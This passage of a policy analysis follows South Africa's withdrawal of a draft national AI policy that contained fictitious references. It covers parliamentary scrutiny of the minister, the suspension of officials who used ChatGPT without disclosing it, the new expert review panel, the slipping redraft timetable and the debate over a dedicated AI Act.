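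Malatsi wrote to Sangoni-Diko on the same day. He said he had ordered the director-general to carry out a full investigation, and he promised "consequence management", the public-service term for holding officials to account. The department says he sent the letter before the ANC published its statement (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament*). The ANC wanted a meeting at the earliest opportunity, but Malatsi wanted to hold it after the investigation. When the committee met him four weeks later, the investigation was still unfinished, which limited what officials were willing to tell MPs.

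MPs first had a chance to confront Malatsi in the budget debate on 12 May. The AI policy was one of the main subjects, which it had not been the year before. Inside Politic reports that Malebo Kobe, an opposition MP, called the incident "a profound breach of trust" and said any minister whose signature was on such a document should have resigned long ago. Brainstorm magazine reports that an MP suggested renaming DCDT the "Department of Hallucinated Technology". Malatsi said an expert panel would guide a new draft.

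### The chairperson's account to other parliaments

On 20 May, six days before the committee questioned Malatsi, Sangoni-Diko described its work at a webinar for parliamentarians from several countries. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's summary, she said parliaments could not effectively regulate what they did not yet fully understand, and should neither rush to legislate nor put off engaging with AI. Her parliament was starting a basic training programme for MPs under the Deputy Speaker. Her committee was working with regulators such as the Film and Publication Board and intended to amend the Electronic Communications Act.

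According to the summary, the committee had been "actively scrutinizing" the policy's development. This description fits the February 2026 briefing better than 2024 and 2025, when the committee's report and workshop did not cover the Framework.

Her explanation of the withdrawal also differs from the minister's. According to the summary, the government withdrew the draft after public input that included feedback about sections written with AI. Malatsi gave the fictitious references as the reason. She may have had other complaints in mind, or the summary may have combined the two problems. She concluded that governments must make AI policy in a way that reflects the values the policy is meant to protect, including transparency and consultation.

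### How the references got in

Malatsi appeared before the committee on 26 May with his director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, and Jeanette Morwane, a senior official working on emerging technologies. ITWeb reported that MPs complained the presentation was too brief and focused on remedies instead of what had happened. The committee's invitation may have encouraged that focus. Although the meeting was about the circumstances of the withdrawal, the Parliament of South Africa (2026) had asked the department in its notice to address the implications, the way forward and consequence management.

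Under questioning, Jordan-Dyani gave the fullest explanation of the references. She said officials had used a document from Chile, one of the countries they had studied for the Framework, as background material. They had translated it from Spanish into English, she said, and the references came from there. Sangoni-Diko asked whether this meant that false references had passed from the Chilean document into South Africa's policy. Moonstone reports that Jordan-Dyani would not confirm this because the investigation was ongoing.

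She also said the two officials the department had suspended acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft, which they had not disclosed at the time.

It isn't clear how these two explanations fit together. The Chilean document might already have contained the false references, which the South African drafters then copied. Or ChatGPT might have invented them while officials were editing or translating a sound document. Moonstone doesn't say how they did the translation. Nobody looked the sources up either way, but the difference matters for any disciplinary case, since copying a bad citation from a foreign document is a more ordinary error than letting a chatbot supply one.

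Subrathie asked whether the department had used AI at any stage of the policy's development and, if so, whether a person had overseen it. Malatsi answered that there had been no red flags about undeclared AI use or the references at any stage when his ministry handled the document. He conceded that his own oversight had fallen short, because "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". The department had learned of the problem from News24. Malatsi was still giving much the same explanation in September, Whitehead reported in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026).

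### Who was responsible

The department had placed two officials on precautionary suspension and did not name them. On 12 May, TechCentral had linked to a story headlined "Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle", which suggests a higher total, but accounts of the committee meeting consistently give two.

MPs worried that the department was using the pair as scapegoats. They pointed out that the draft had gone through several stages of drafting, review and approval, and asked whether the fault lay with the system. Jordan-Dyani replied that the department did not want a punitive process or a scapegoat, and that suspension was not a finding of guilt. It had appointed an investigating officer and people to chair disciplinary hearings, which she expected to start within weeks. The department intended to finish the process within 60 days and would then report to the committee.

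Malatsi went further towards accepting the MPs' point. An honest account, he said, would show "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

Nobody noticed the false references at any stage of government approval, which supports his view. Senior officials and ministers don't normally check a bibliography and would have assumed that DCDT had done so. But that makes the department's own check more important, and makes it less plausible that the failure ended with two members of staff. The minister had signed the notice that opened the document.

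### New rules for using AI

Adil Nchabeleng of the uMkhonto weSizwe party said there was nothing wrong in principle with officials relying on AI, and asked what guidelines the department had. Malatsi agreed. In answer to the question about guidelines, he said staff should disclose their use of AI, and the department should have its own means of checking documents in case they don't. "In the absence of these systems, we found ourselves vulnerable," he said, which amounts to admitting that the department had been writing national AI policy without an effective way to check how its own staff used AI.

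Jordan-Dyani told MPs about a new internal policy on responsible AI use, with requirements for disclosure, validation and accountability. Reports differ on whether it was already in force. The Citizen says the department had already imposed it, and Mzekandaba says it had been through the department's governance structures and was being enforced. Moonstone says only that the department had begun developing a framework. The department was also working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance that other departments could use.

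Malatsi's second requirement, that someone open every cited source before publication, is more useful than the disclosure rule. It would have caught these references whether or not anyone had used ChatGPT. A disclosure rule depends on the honesty of the person with the most to lose by disclosing, and the two officials had kept quiet.

### The expert review panel

Malatsi had appointed a seven-member National AI Expert Review Panel earlier in May:

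- **Benjamin Rosman** (chair), a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, where he heads its Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery Institute
- **Vukosi Marivate**, who directs an institute for data science and AI at the University of Pretoria
- **Alison Gillwald**, of the University of Cape Town and the think tank Research ICT Africa
- **Heather Irvine**, co-head of the technology sector at the law firm Bowmans
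- **Tshepo Feela**, a member of the National Planning Commission
- **Jabu Mtsweni**, head of cyber and information security at the state's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research
- **Lufuno Tshikalange**, an advocate at Tshikosi Attorneys

The panel advises the minister, and the department writes the new draft. According to Mzekandaba, the panel's mandate is to assess the withdrawn draft's policy positions and evidence, identify sections to revise, expand or remove, and recommend real, published sources to replace the fictitious ones. The mandate also requires the panel to answer specific questions from the minister in writing and to give a final opinion on whether the new draft reflects its advice and whether any serious concerns remain.

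Replacing the fictitious sources could leave false claims in the draft. If a claim rested on a paper that doesn't exist, finding a real paper that agrees with it would correct the bibliography without testing whether the claim is true. The panel can also recommend removing a policy position altogether, which would avoid this problem, but only if it treats each false reference as a reason to doubt the sentence that cites it.

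MPs had several objections to the panel. They asked how Malatsi had chosen its members and why he preferred a small group to a colloquium of many interested parties. He said that the members were globally recognised and came from academia, governance, technology and cybersecurity, and that the department would still consult others. His reply addressed the panel's expertise better than its representativeness. For example, none of the seven members comes from a trade union, although Jordan-Dyani had told MPs in February that job losses were AI's main risk.

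Malatsi said the members would work without pay and that the department would cover only expenses such as transport and venues. The department also required them to declare conflicts of interest.

In an exchange about whether the department needed outsiders because it lacked the ability to lead AI policy itself, Malatsi said, "The truth of the matter is we don't [have that ability]." He hoped the staff would learn from working with the panel. His answer raises a practical difficulty because the same department is still responsible for writing the new draft.

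Malatsi also defended the withdrawn text, telling MPs that much of its substance "had not been widely contested" before the News24 report. This is weak evidence that the substance was sound, because the draft had been public for only 15 days by then, more than six weeks remained for comment, and some people had already objected. Brainstorm reports that experts in various industries had asked for simpler wording and less bureaucracy.

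### A timetable that slipped again

The department told MPs that the panel would start in June, review the old draft in July and bring its recommendations together in August. Officials would write the new draft by the end of September, and the panel would review it in October. The draft would go to the Cabinet in November and December, and the department would publish it for comment in January 2027. Malatsi said he still hoped to have a final policy by the end of the financial year, on 31 March 2027.

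The last step was unrealistic. If the department allowed 60 days for comment again, a consultation that opened in January would close in March at the earliest. Officials would then have had a few weeks at most to read the submissions, revise the policy and take it back to the Cabinet. Malatsi acknowledged that the date depended on Cabinet processes and the rules for public comment, but he wanted to move quickly to avoid a long "policy vacuum".

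By September the earlier steps had slipped too. Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that Malatsi now said the new draft would be ready by March. In late October, van Rooyen (2026) wrote in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the draft was due to go to the Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. Whitehead (2026) reported in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that March is the earliest the Cabinet could approve the draft for comment, and that the public will not see it until then.

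So the draft would reach the public at about the time the government was supposed to adopt the final version under the May plan. With another 60-day consultation, comments would close in May 2027 at the earliest, more than a year after Malatsi withdrew the first draft.

### The November meeting and the proposal for an AI Act

When the committee returned to the subject in November 2026, the officials rewriting the policy said they had no mandate to brief MPs on it, according to a TechCentral report of 24 November and Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026).

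One possible reason is that the Cabinet had not yet seen the new draft, and officials are often reluctant to discuss a document before ministers have approved it. But the Cabinet had not approved the first draft either when officials described its pillars to the same committee in February. The department may have become more cautious after its embarrassment in April. The redrafting team's deadline of 30 November was also still a week away, so some of the text may not have been settled. Neither reason would have stopped officials from telling MPs about the timetable or the panel's work.

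The Constitution allows the committee to require a report despite the lack of a mandate. But MPs had no clear promise of a part in the redraft. The Citizen quotes Malatsi as saying in May that an internal drafting team would ensure "Parliament retains a prominent role" in finalising the policy. In Mzekandaba's version of the same remark, the department keeps the prominent role. Her version makes more sense, because he was talking about the department's own staff.

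The committee was meanwhile considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. In April, a legal commentary in Polity (2026) had called a single Act unlikely in the near future because the draft policy dealt with AI sector by sector. The months without a policy have strengthened the case for legislation, at least from the committee's point of view, since it could rewrite a bill. Section 73 of the Constitution also lets a committee or an individual member of the Assembly introduce a bill without waiting for the minister.

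Whoever sponsors it, an Act would have to settle matters that the withdrawn draft left vague, such as whether a new AI regulator or an existing one has the final say when they disagree. It could also make the draft's proposals enforceable in court, including the requirement that every institution using AI name someone accountable for it. Funding would be harder to legislate for, because only the finance minister may introduce a bill that imposes a national levy. If a levy were to pay for something like the proposed AI Insurance Superfund, that rule could prevent the committee from introducing the bill. The committee would also need drafters who understand AI, and the minister has said that his own department lacks the expertise to lead on the subject.

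ANC members of the committee have stressed different sides of the question. Subrathie has asked more than once whether regulation would stifle innovation. Sangoni-Diko told an industry symposium on 29 July that governance should count as a strategic advantage (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*). Her argument supports having rules, but putting them in an Act would make them harder to adapt, because Parliament would have to pass another bill to change them. A short Act that set out duties and powers and left technical detail to regulations would reduce that problem, though it would also hand much of the detail back to the executive.
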